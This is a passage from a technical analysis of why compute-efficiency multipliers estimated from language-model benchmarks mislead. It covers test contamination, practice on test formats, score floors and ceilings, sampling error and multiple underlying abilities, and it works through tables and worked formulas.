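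A small model trained on test questions or formats can therefore score well above chance at a scale where the baseline models still score at chance. The table shows the consequences, assuming that scores follow straight lines from these two starting points and that such training doesn't raise the score of a model as large as Llama 2-70B. The smallest newer model in the study used about 7×10^21 FLOP of training compute.

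| Compute of a model with practice | Points above guessing | Compute needed without practice | Apparent multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×10^21 FLOP | 16 | 5.5×10^22 FLOP | 8× |
| 3×10^22 FLOP | 24 | 1.3×10^23 FLOP | 4× |
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 2.5×10^23 FLOP | 2.5× |
| 8.4×10^23 FLOP | 45 | 8.4×10^23 FLOP | 1× |

The exact values depend on those assumptions, but regardless of them, the same practice is worth the most compute to models that would otherwise be guessing. Other factors also affect how multipliers vary with model size, however. On MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues found a much higher gain for the larger half of the major developers' models than for the smaller half.

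The choice of baseline family can exaggerate the effect further. Every Pythia model scored at about the guessing rate on MMLU, so comparing a newer model with that family would give no finite efficiency multiplier. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models, whose pre-training text included instruction data, looked far better than Pythia or Llama 2. After equal fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

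### Knowing the answer and picking the letter

Leaked questions could explain the newer models' lead on MMLU, since the questions had more time to get into those models' training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the effect of leaks from the effect of practice with the format by changing how models answer the questions. In the usual MMLU format, the model is given four lettered options and picks a letter. In a cloze evaluation, it is given only the question, and the researchers check which answer text it rates as most probable.

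| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze | Newer models' lead, lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |
| ARC (school science) | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |

(None of the cloze differences is statistically significant.)

ARC and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, and newer models had no clear advantage on them until researchers recast the questions as multiple choice with lettered answers. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were evidently better at multiple-choice tests but not noticeably more knowledgeable. Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions prepared for MMLU also removed most of the gap between older and newer models on ARC and HellaSwag, so the practice questions only had to share the test's format.

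This result fits the evidence on factual recall, where models of a given size have improved on multiple-choice tests but barely on questions without answer choices.

### Harder benchmarks

The benchmarks on Hugging Face's second leaderboard were meant to be harder and less contaminated. Hugging Face considered GPQA safe from contamination because access to the questions was restricted, and MuSR and MMLU-Pro safe because they were new. The newer models still led on all of them.

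| Benchmark | Newer models' lead | Difference after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

Practice on the test task removed the whole lead on GPQA and MuSR, where questions were least likely to have leaked. Keeping questions secret therefore protects a benchmark from contamination, but models can still be trained on the test task.

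A statistically significant lead remained only on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. It may partly reflect real progress and partly practice that the fine-tuning didn't match. The practice questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomly removed wrong options until four were left, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after practice and was no longer significant. MATH Level 5 problems contain much more mathematical notation than the practice problems did. Base models also mostly scored below 15% on MATH Level 5, which leaves little room for a difference.

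The need for suitable practice material limits this method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that preparing models equally for a test generally takes substantial fine-tuning, and that for many tasks the material is expensive or doesn't exist. Fine-tuning their 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with 400 hours for running the tests.

### Is practice cheating?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it cheating to train a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests. They compare it to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and the organisers responded by letting everyone do it. They think evaluators can't effectively detect or forbid this kind of practice, so evaluators should give every model the same preparation.

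Whether the resulting gain counts as efficiency depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. People use GSM8K to test whether a model can solve arithmetic word problems, and a model that has learned to solve them from 600,000 examples can. The gap vanishes because the older models acquire the same skill during fine-tuning, which shows that any older model could have had it for a negligible amount of compute. It doesn't show that the newer models' skill was fake. As with the exercises in phi-1's training data, the multiplier applies only to that kind of problem.

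MMLU, by contrast, is meant to measure knowledge, and having models pick a letter is only a convenient way to collect their answers. If a gain disappears when models answer without picking a letter, it shouldn't count as more efficient learning of chemistry or law.

Developers nearly always adapt a base model before releasing it, so a lead that disappears after brief fine-tuning matters little to users. The multiplier measured after models receive the same fine-tuning is therefore more useful to forecasters, unless they specifically want to know how base models score as released.

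### Fresh questions for GSM8K

Testing models on new questions of the same kind shows how much their scores depend on a benchmark's particular questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K with 1,205 new problems, without help from language models. Their employer, Scale AI, kept the problems private at first.

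Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k only works if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then ran several checks. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other testers solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems are, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

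| Models | Change from GSM8K to GSM1k |
|---|---|
| Worst cases | About 8 points lower |
| Phi and Mistral families | Lower for almost every version and size; Phi-2 fell by 6 points |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families | Lower, but less consistently |
| Leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models; Mistral Large | Little or no drop |

An 8-point drop on GSM8K corresponds to a multiplier 1.5 to 1.7 times too high, given the slopes of roughly 35 to 48 points estimated above. This error is modest compared with many published gains, but at a slope of 17 points the multiplier would be about three times too high.

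Phi-2 kept most of its advantage on the new problems in GSM1k. It still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many weights. But these problems are in the style of GSM8K, so training on similar problems would help a model solve them. GSM1k therefore can't show how much of Phi-2's advantage comes from such training.

Leaked questions seem to explain only part of the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they may have been trained on it, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with a reward for each correct step, had one of the largest drops although it didn't assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest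 that some developers collected data very similar to the benchmark, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

They suggest that the leading models did well either because their developers filtered the training data carefully or because the models can solve the problems whether or not the problems were in that data. They think ability is the more likely explanation, because Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for its largest model alone. If they are right, leaked test questions inflate the scores of small models more than those of large ones, which would again make small models look too efficient.

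### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Contamination can also make an ineffective post-training method look effective. In 2025, reinforcement learning sharply raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 even with spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this mainly to contamination. On this account, the problems were already in the model's training data, and almost any further training made it more likely to produce the answers.

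The researchers tested the idea on RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems with a chosen number of steps. They reasoned that only correct rewards should meaningfully improve the model's performance on problems that couldn't have been in its training data. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did improve on these problems.

RandomCalculation tests long sums, which differ from the competition mathematics in MATH-500. A useless reward might also raise a score by reinforcing a habit the model already had, such as how it sets out its work. Even so, a gain that doesn't require correct rewards is poor evidence for the training method, and researchers would need to repeat the experiment on other model families before converting the gain into an efficiency multiplier.

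### A statistical test on AIME 2025

A yearly contest provides a natural experiment, because models released before it cannot have trained on its questions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues, who found that the boundary of attainable scores moved little on most benchmarks, looked for contamination in AIME 2025 by comparing 90 results from models released before and after 6 February 2025.

Newer models tend to be better at mathematics anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove nothing. The researchers instead used each model's score on MATH-500 to predict its score on AIME. If both scores follow S-shaped curves in compute, their log-odds should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The fitted equation is

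$$\text{logit}(y) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(m) + \gamma P$$

where $y$ is the AIME score, $m$ is the MATH-500 score, and $P$ is 1 for models released after the contest. All the models came out after MATH-500, so leaks from that test could affect both groups. Leaks from AIME 2025 could affect only the later group, and would make $\gamma$ positive.

The estimate of $\gamma$ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so there is no clear evidence of inflated scores, although the test could have missed a modest effect. If MATH-500 leaked more into the later models' training data, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which could hide a leak from AIME. Reasoning training could have the opposite effect by helping more on AIME, the harder contest, than on MATH-500. The test also can't detect practice on older AIME problems, which developers can use legitimately.

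### Repetition, model size and later training

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak directly by deliberately putting test questions into the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment that trained small models on text containing anywhere from zero to many copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size.

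The researchers also fitted curves for how the loss on the test questions falls with compute. According to the fit, including a single copy of the test set can bring the loss below the level that training on the clean text could reach with any amount of compute. Measured by loss, the compute-equivalent gain from that copy would be infinite. This illustrates how badly a leak can distort a multiplier, although the result comes from an extrapolated curve and a lower loss need not mean a proportionally higher score.

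Later training on other text reduces the advantage a model gains from a leaked test set. Training on more fresh text lowered the loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones, which were forgetting what they had memorised. The extra text began to raise the loss at 32 copies of the test set for models with 34 million weights, and at a single copy for models with 93 million. Larger models thus gained more from a leak at first but lost the advantage more readily.

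*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) likewise found that the effect of leaked questions grows with repetition and largely fades as training continues. For questions repeated 144 times, the effect was still statistically significant after further training on five times the compute-optimal amount of text. It was also significant for the questions repeated least, but not for those in between, which is hard to explain except by chance.

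Developers train many current models for far longer than that. Llama 3-8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight, over 90 times the usual recommendation of 20, so the effect of a few copies of a test early in its training would probably have faded. Llama 2-70B was trained on only about 29 tokens per weight. The timing of a leak may therefore matter more than its presence, and the effect of exam-style material that developers add near the end of training has the least time to fade.

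Post-training can bring back the effect of leaked test questions after it has faded from the base model's scores. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) added five copies of test sets early in a further round of pre-training. The contaminated models' scores jumped, then fell back to those of clean models. Post-training reopened the gap in some cases, by up to 4 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in that family. Training on worked answers generally reopened it more than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

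At a slope of 17, a 4-point gap would inflate the measured gain from post-training by a factor of 1.7. A developer who checked only the base model would have missed the problem. But the study's error bars don't include the variation between repeated training runs, so a gap of this size in one small model is only suggestive.

### Which multipliers need correcting

Experiments that train the improved model and the baseline on the same text, such as the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, need little correction because any test questions or formats in that text are in both models' training data. The risk of a misleading estimate is greatest in comparisons between developers or between years, especially when the baseline consists of small models from before late 2023.

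| Benchmark | Main problem | Correction the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Practice; leaks or close copies in some families | Divide by 2.5 to 3.5 for practice; by up to 1.7 for dependence on the specific questions |
| MMLU | Practice with lettered options | Divide by about 2, more for small models |
| MMLU-Pro | Practice with lettered options | Remove a third to two-thirds of the gain in points |
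| GPQA, MuSR | Practice with lettered options | Treat the early lead of newer base models as practice |
| MATH-500 | Leaks in Qwen2.5 | Leave out Qwen2.5 or use new problems |
| AIME 2025 | Practice on similar contests | None for leaks so far |

The GSM8K corrections for leaks and for practice overlap, so dividing by both would probably overcorrect. They also apply to different models. The leading commercial models need little or no correction for leaks, according to GSM1k, but nobody outside the companies can correct for practice by fine-tuning them all on equal terms.

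Mertens and colleagues estimated a 7.5× gain on MMLU-Pro. If practice accounted for a third of that gain on a log scale, the multiplier would fall to about 4×, and if it accounted for two-thirds, to about 2×. Their sample covers different models and a longer period, so these figures are rough.

The corrections for practice shouldn't be compounded over later years, because learning to handle lettered options improves a model's scores only once, and the models of 2024 already gained little from more practice. Comparisons between two recent models may therefore need a much smaller correction, if their developers prepared them for the same kinds of test.

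## Floors, ceilings and small samples

A compute multiplier can be far off even when no questions have leaked and no model was trained specifically for the test. The calculation divides a gain in points by a slope, and both numbers become unreliable when models score near the test's floor or ceiling, or when the test has few questions.

### Minerva's gains on four benchmarks

Minerva is a group of three mathematics models that Google made by further training its general PaLM models on mathematical web pages and scientific papers (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). The usual cleaning of web text removes much of the mathematical notation, but Google kept it. Google also tried majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions to a problem and submits the most common answer.

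Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains by drawing straight lines through PaLM's scores. The table shows their estimates next to the scores of the smallest Minerva model. OCWCourses consists of university science problems, and MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

| Benchmark | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 8B | Gain | Minerva 8B with voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
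| MATH | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 14.1% | 1,700× | 25.4% | 1,200,000× |
| OCWCourses | 1.5% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 67× | 12.5% | 2,400× |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 33.0% | 56.5% | 16.2% | 5× | 28.4% | 6× |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 5× | 43.4% | 12× |

The extra training added 12.6 points on MATH, 12.1 on GSM8K and 13.6 on MMLU-STEM. The multipliers differ so much because PaLM's own scores rose by only 4 points per tenfold increase in compute on MATH, compared with 29 on GSM8K and 20 on MMLU-STEM. For MATH, the calculation is

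$$10^{12.6/4.0} \approx 1{,}400$$

The estimate is 1,600×, close to the published 1,700×, when it starts from the fitted line's value for the smallest PaLM instead of that model's actual score. On GSM8K, the same method gives about 2.5×, half the published figure.

The figure of 1.2 million is hard to believe. The smallest PaLM took about 4×10^22 FLOP to train, so matching the 25% that Minerva with voting scored on high-school problems would take more than 4×10^28 FLOP, roughly a hundred times as much as the largest training runs of 2025.

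The straight line fits poorly because PaLM's MATH score was only starting to rise from the floor. It rose by 2.9 points from the small model to the medium one and by 4.4 points from the medium to the large. A sigmoid from 0 to 100%, fitted to the same three scores, gives about 200× for the extra training and about 1,000× with voting. Switching from the line to the sigmoid therefore cuts the first estimate by a factor of eight and the second by a factor of more than a thousand.

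Comparing two models directly gives a lower bound on the gain without fitting a curve. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH, and the largest PaLM took about 67 times as much compute to train as the smallest PaLM, so the gain is more than 67× before counting Minerva's extra training. The bound falls to about 55× after including the 164 billion tokens the smallest Minerva saw on top of PaLM's 780 billion. It is still somewhat high because Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size.

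The same bound is much weaker on OCWCourses, which has only 272 problems. The three PaLM models solved 4, 16 and 19 of them, and the smallest Minerva solved 21, so whether the estimate is "more than 67×" or "less than 67×" depends on a difference of two problems.

Some of the contrast between MATH and GSM8K is probably real. MATH problems contain far more notation than GSM8K problems, which are mostly plain words. If ordinary web text has lost its notation, training a model on much more of that text may not teach it much competition mathematics.

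### Models that score no better than guessing

GPQA Diamond has a higher floor, at 25%. Epoch AI lists scores for four models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3×10^23 FLOP | 32% |
| Llama 3-8B | 7.2×10^23 FLOP | 30% |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 8.0×10^23 FLOP | 21% |
| Llama 2-70B | 8.1×10^23 FLOP | 25% |

A line through these scores slopes downwards, so it can't give a sensible multiplier for any technique. A floor can inflate the estimate, but it can also hide a real gain. If a technique makes training three times as efficient and the improved model still scores at chance, the gain appears to be 1×. Near the floor, the same technique can therefore appear to give no gain or a millionfold gain, depending on whether it lifts the model just above chance.

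Models that misunderstand the question format can score below the guessing rate, as Mistral 7B probably did with 14% on GPQA Diamond. Training such a model only to answer in the right format could raise its score by 11 points without teaching it any science. At a slope of 12, that would look like an 8× efficiency gain.

### Ceilings and faulty questions

Near the ceiling, more compute hardly raises the baseline's score, so dividing the improved model's lead in score by that small slope exaggerates the efficiency gain. If the improved model has also reached the ceiling, the test can't measure its lead.

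Wrong answer keys lower a test's ceiling but do little harm in the middle of the range. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and every model fails those questions. Each score is then 95% of what it should be. The gain and the slope shrink by the same factor, so the straight-line multiplier doesn't change.

Researchers who wrongly assume that a perfect score is possible will misjudge efficiency gains near the top of the scale. In the earlier example of a sigmoid with a ceiling of 95%, a rise from 80% to 90% corresponded to an 18× efficiency gain. If researchers set that ceiling at 100%, they would estimate a gain of only 7×.

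Faults also tend to cluster in the same subjects. MMLU Redux checked MMLU's answer keys and found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) ranked MMLU's subjects by how clearly each one separates better models from worse ones, and 10 of those 20 were among the 20 lowest. This is limited evidence of clustering, because MMLU has 57 subjects and chance alone would put about seven of the 20 there. Still, if a technique mainly helps in an error-ridden subject, MMLU's overall score will understate its benefit.

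### The error in a multiplier

Let $G$ be the gain in points and $b$ the slope, and let $s_G$ and $s_b$ be their standard errors, which measure the typical size of a random error. The base-10 logarithm of the multiplier is $m = G/b$. If the two errors are independent and $s_b$ is small compared with $b$, the standard error of $m$ is

$$s_m \approx \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{s_G^2 + m^2 s_b^2}$$

A flat slope increases the error because $b$ is in the denominator. An uncertain slope matters more for large multipliers because $m$ multiplies the error in the slope. Since $m$ is a logarithm, an error in it multiplies or divides the estimate.

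Much of $s_G$ comes from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the developers could have used. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points. For the difference between two independent scores, it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 5.0 points. Dividing by the slope of 12 gives a standard error of 0.42 for $m$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 0.82, and

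$$10^{0.82} \approx 6.6$$

The efficiency multiplier could be too high or too low by a factor of 6.6 by chance. A 10-point gain corresponds to a multiplier of 6.8×, with an interval from 1.03× to 45×.

This assumes that the slope is exactly 12. If the slope has a standard error of 3, the margin grows from a factor of 6.6 to 8.3 for a 10-point gain and to 14 for a 20-point gain.

Slopes estimated from two models are much less certain than that. For example, the slope between the two larger Llama 3.1 models on GPQA Diamond is about 9, with a standard error of 5.6 if the standard deviations that Epoch AI lists are the standard errors of the two scores. The true slope could then be zero, so the multiplier would have no upper limit.

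The formula also shows why estimates are much less precise near floors and ceilings. Scores near 0% or 100% vary less by chance, but the slope of a sigmoid shrinks even faster there, so the ratio of error to slope grows. The table shows the margin for a hypothetical test with 198 questions and no answer options, where the baseline's slope is 12 in the middle of the curve.

| Score of both models | Standard error of the difference | Slope | 95% margin for the multiplier |
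|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 12 | 6.6× either way |
| 20% or 80% | 4.0 points | 7.7 | 11× either way |
| 10% or 90% | 3.0 points | 4.3 | 23× either way |
| 5% or 95% | 2.2 points | 2.3 | 76× either way |

### Testing both models on the same questions

The margin of 6.6× is calculated as if each model had answered its own random set of questions, but normally both models answer the same ones. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the difference between them changes little.

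Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference question by question. When two scores have the standard errors $s_A$ and $s_B$ and the correlation between the models' results on individual questions is $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on GPQA Diamond falls from 5.0 points to 3.6, and the margin for the multiplier narrows from 6.6× to 3.8×. With a correlation of 0.7, the margin would be 2.8×. Researchers can account for this correlation only if they have each model's answers, so the wider margin applies to surveys of published totals, such as the one by Davidson and colleagues.

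A model's answers to the same question can also vary from run to run. Miller gives an example with 198 questions in which two models each answer every question once. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between them only if it is at least 13.2 points. If the models answer each question ten times, 7.5 points are enough. At a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, these thresholds correspond to gains of about 13× and 4×. A single run on a test of this size will therefore often miss a technique that improves a model as much as five times the compute would.

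Making the model always give its likeliest answer removes this variation but can make the sampling error worse. A question the model would get right 60% of the time becomes a certain success, and one it would get right 40% of the time becomes a certain failure. The score then depends more on which questions the benchmark contains. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the smallest variance that repeated answers can achieve.

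Large benchmarks can be less precise than their number of questions suggests. DROP, the reading test on which InstructGPT lost points, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. DROP was therefore only as precise as a test with about 1,000 unrelated questions.

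### Random variation in training

A score could also change if developers repeated the training with different random starting weights or with the text in another order, because the resulting model would be slightly different. To measure this, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion weights each. The variation between repeated runs closely tracked the variation between the last few checkpoints (versions of the model saved at intervals) of a single run. Researchers can therefore estimate the noise without repeating the training.

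On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points. That range is equivalent to a 1.4-fold difference in compute if scores rise 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a 3.7-fold difference if they rise 3 points. Adding questions doesn't always reduce this variation enough, because scores on some benchmarks have little sampling error but still vary a lot between checkpoints.

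Heineman and colleagues compared this noise with each benchmark's signal, meaning the gap between the best and worst of 25 models trained on different text. They checked how often the better of two training texts for a 150-million-weight model was also better for a billion-weight model. They also used models with up to a billion weights to predict the score of a 13-billion-weight model.

| Benchmark | Signal divided by noise | Correct choices between two texts | Error in the predicted score |
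|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 68% | 2.5% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% | 4.3% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 74% | 9.2% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 51% | 11.9% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46% | 38.6% |

(The errors are relative to the larger model's actual score.)

On MATH and GSM8K, comparing small models identified the better training text no more often than chance. Models of this size mostly score near the floor, so a multiplier from small experiments is weak evidence of the efficiency gain on either benchmark. Several of the highest published multipliers come from mathematics.

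One remedy is to measure how much probability a model assigns to the correct answer, even if it would not have produced that answer. This measure can improve while the score is still zero. Using it raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.9 to 89 on MATH and from 1.2 to 7 on GSM8K, and cut the prediction error on GSM8K from 38.6% to 5.9%. But on SQuAD, a reading test, the prediction error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. The measure can also penalise a model for solving a problem differently from the reference solution. Lewkowycz and colleagues show correct solutions by Minerva that take a completely different approach.

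Averaging the scores of several checkpoints takes fewer resources and doesn't change what the test measures. Heineman and colleagues found that it improved predictions on 20 of 30 benchmarks. They also chose between training texts more reliably with 16 of MMLU's subjects than with the whole test, so a smaller benchmark is sometimes better.

### Yearly rates from a handful of models

Small samples of models can distort an estimate as much as small samples of questions. MIRI's December 2025 estimate of 60× a year, for example, combines separate trends in the least compute needed to reach each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

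The last column of the table shows how much each rate changes when the author leaves out one record-setting model at a time and finds the new record holders.

| Index level | Record-setting models | Efficiency gain per year | Range when one model is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 8× to 33× |
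| 25 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | – |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | – |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | – |

The median of the twelve rates is 16×. The 60× figure is their weighted geometric mean, with weights that the author chose by judgement and set to zero for the top three levels. Without level 45, the weighted mean would be about 25×.

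The models at level 45 appeared within seven months of each other, so converting their trend to a yearly rate magnifies any error. xAI's Grok 3 reached the level first. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. The author acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week.

One reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. Many people believe that these models' developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a great advance by comparison. The reader also thought the range of the rates suggested that the method was unreliable. When less certain compute estimates were included, the rate at one level was above 10^16.

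The author then removed both models, and the weighted mean fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The reader withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but still thought the mean had fallen a lot for what was practically the removal of one model. Neither trusted the exact figures, but the author argued that most of the rates were well above the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues had estimated for pre-training. The author's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

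That defence supports the claim that models caught up faster than 3× a year, at least if longer reasoning and practice for the tests count as progress, but it doesn't support any comparison between levels. At four of the nine levels with a range, the rate can be in the thousands or higher when a single model is left out. The choice of data matters just as much. Using only the most confident compute estimates lowered the rate at level 10 from 70× to 1.2×.

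The method is especially sensitive to errors that understate a model's compute, because it selects the models with the lowest compute. An early version of the analysis gave rates around 200× a year, largely because a database had the wrong compute for two models. Missing data can have a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would have made the trend less steep, but OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute.

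### How much spread chance would produce

Even if a technique has the same true multiplier on ten benchmarks, the estimates will differ by chance, and the highest will typically be about 3.1 standard errors above the lowest. The table converts this gap into a ratio between the highest and lowest estimated multipliers. It assumes scores near 50%, known slopes, and published totals instead of question-by-question comparisons.

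| Questions per benchmark | Slope of 12 | Slope of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 20× | about 140,000× |
| 1,000 | 4× | about 200× |
| 5,000 | 1.8× | 11× |

On ten tests the size of GPQA Diamond, chance alone would typically make the largest multiplier 20 times the smallest. If the slopes were nearly flat, chance could produce a larger spread than any in the survey by Davidson and colleagues.

Several reported differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI's multiplier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, which is within the margin of error for GPQA Diamond alone. Extra Python training gave the smallest Code Llama a gain of 3.1× in Python and 1× in Java, but on 164 problems a 10-point improvement is barely distinguishable from chance. The spread in the MIRI analysis, from 2× to 30,000×, is no wider than the changes caused by leaving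 out one model.

Other differences are far too large to be due to chance. The clearest cases are models that beat a much larger baseline on one test and score well below it on another. The table compares each model's score on the weaker test with the baseline's score on that test.

| Model | Gain on its stronger test | Weaker test | Score needed for the same gain | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
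| InstructGPT, 1.3B | More than 130× on human preference | HellaSwag | 78.1% | 55.2% |
| Minerva 8B | More than 67× on MATH | GSM8K | 56.5% | 16.2% |
| phi-1 | More than 220× in Python | Julia | 21.1% | 0.6% |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfalls, which range from 20 to 40 points. Even on a test with only 164 questions, it rarely changes the difference between two scores by more than 11 points. A poorly fitted curve can't explain them, because none of these comparisons uses a fitted slope. But the comparisons support a smaller spread in gains than the published point estimates do. For Minerva, those estimates are 1,700× on MATH and 5× on GSM8K, a 340-fold difference. The direct comparisons show only that the gain was above 67× on MATH and, because the smallest Minerva also scored below the 62-billion-weight PaLM, under 8× on GSM8K.

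## How many separate abilities benchmarks measure

The smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on human preference but scored 23 points lower on HellaSwag. If both tests measured the same single ability, the model with more of it would have done better on both, so the scores must depend on at least two abilities. Even without measurement error, multipliers can differ between benchmarks if techniques raise these abilities in different proportions than extra compute does.

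### One ability would give one multiplier

Suppose each model has a single ability, $\theta$, and its score on benchmark $b$ is $f_b(\theta)$. The curve $f_b$ always rises with ability but can have a different shape for each benchmark. More compute raises the ability of the baseline family, so call its ability at compute $C$ $h(C)$. An improved model trained with compute $C$ has ability $\theta_1$. The baseline family matches the improved model's score at the compute $C'$ where

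$$f_b(h(C')) = f_b(\theta_1)$$

A curve that always rises never takes the same value twice, so the two sides are equal only if $h(C') = \theta_1$. This equation does not depend on the benchmark, so the required compute $C'$, and therefore the multiplier $C'/C$, is the same on every benchmark.

The straight-line method shows why. Let one unit of ability be worth $\lambda_b$ points on benchmark $b$, let tenfold compute raise ability by $c$, and let the technique raise it by $t$. The gain in points is $\lambda_b t$ and the slope is $\lambda_b c$, so

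$$\log_{10}\frac{C'}{C} = \frac{\lambda_b t}{\lambda_b c} = \frac{t}{c}$$

If benchmarks all measured a single ability, a technique would raise scores slowly on any benchmark where compute raised them slowly, and the two effects would cancel in the estimated efficiency multiplier. A shallow slope therefore couldn't produce a high multiplier without measurement error. This argument fails at a test's floor or ceiling, where models of different ability get the same score.

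Equal multipliers across benchmarks would not prove that the benchmarks measure only one ability. A technique that completes the same training with fewer operations, for example, would raise several abilities in the same proportions as compute does, so it would have the same multiplier on every benchmark.

### Two abilities can give very different multipliers

Suppose scores depend on a general factor and an instruction factor. Extra compute mainly raises the general factor, and a post-training technique mainly raises the instruction factor.

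| Change | General factor | Instruction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | +1 | +0.1 |
| The technique | +0.2 | +1.5 |

A knowledge test has a loading of 1 on the general factor and 0.1 on the instruction factor. Ten times the compute raises its score by $1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.01$, and the technique raises it by $1 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.35$. The multiplier is

$$10^{0.35/1.01} \approx 2.2$$

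An instruction test has loadings of 0.3 and 1. Compute raises its score by $0.3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, and the technique raises it by $0.3 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 1.5 = 1.56$:

$$10^{1.56/0.4} \approx 7{,}900$$

The second multiplier is about 3,600 times the first, although nobody leaked a question and every score is exact.

The technique is worth 0.2 powers of ten of compute on the general factor and 15 on the instruction factor. Each test's result is the average of these two numbers, weighted by each factor's share of the test's slope. The instruction factor supplies 1% of the slope on the knowledge test and 25% on the instruction test, so the result on the instruction test is $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 15 = 3.9$ powers of ten. A test of the instruction factor alone would have a multiplier of 10^15. No developer could use that much compute, so this multiplier shows little more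 than that general training hardly teaches the skill.

High multipliers are also sensitive to how much compute raises a factor. If ten times the compute raised the instruction factor by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the instruction test's multiplier would fall from 7,900× to about 1,300×, while the knowledge test's would stay at 2.2×.

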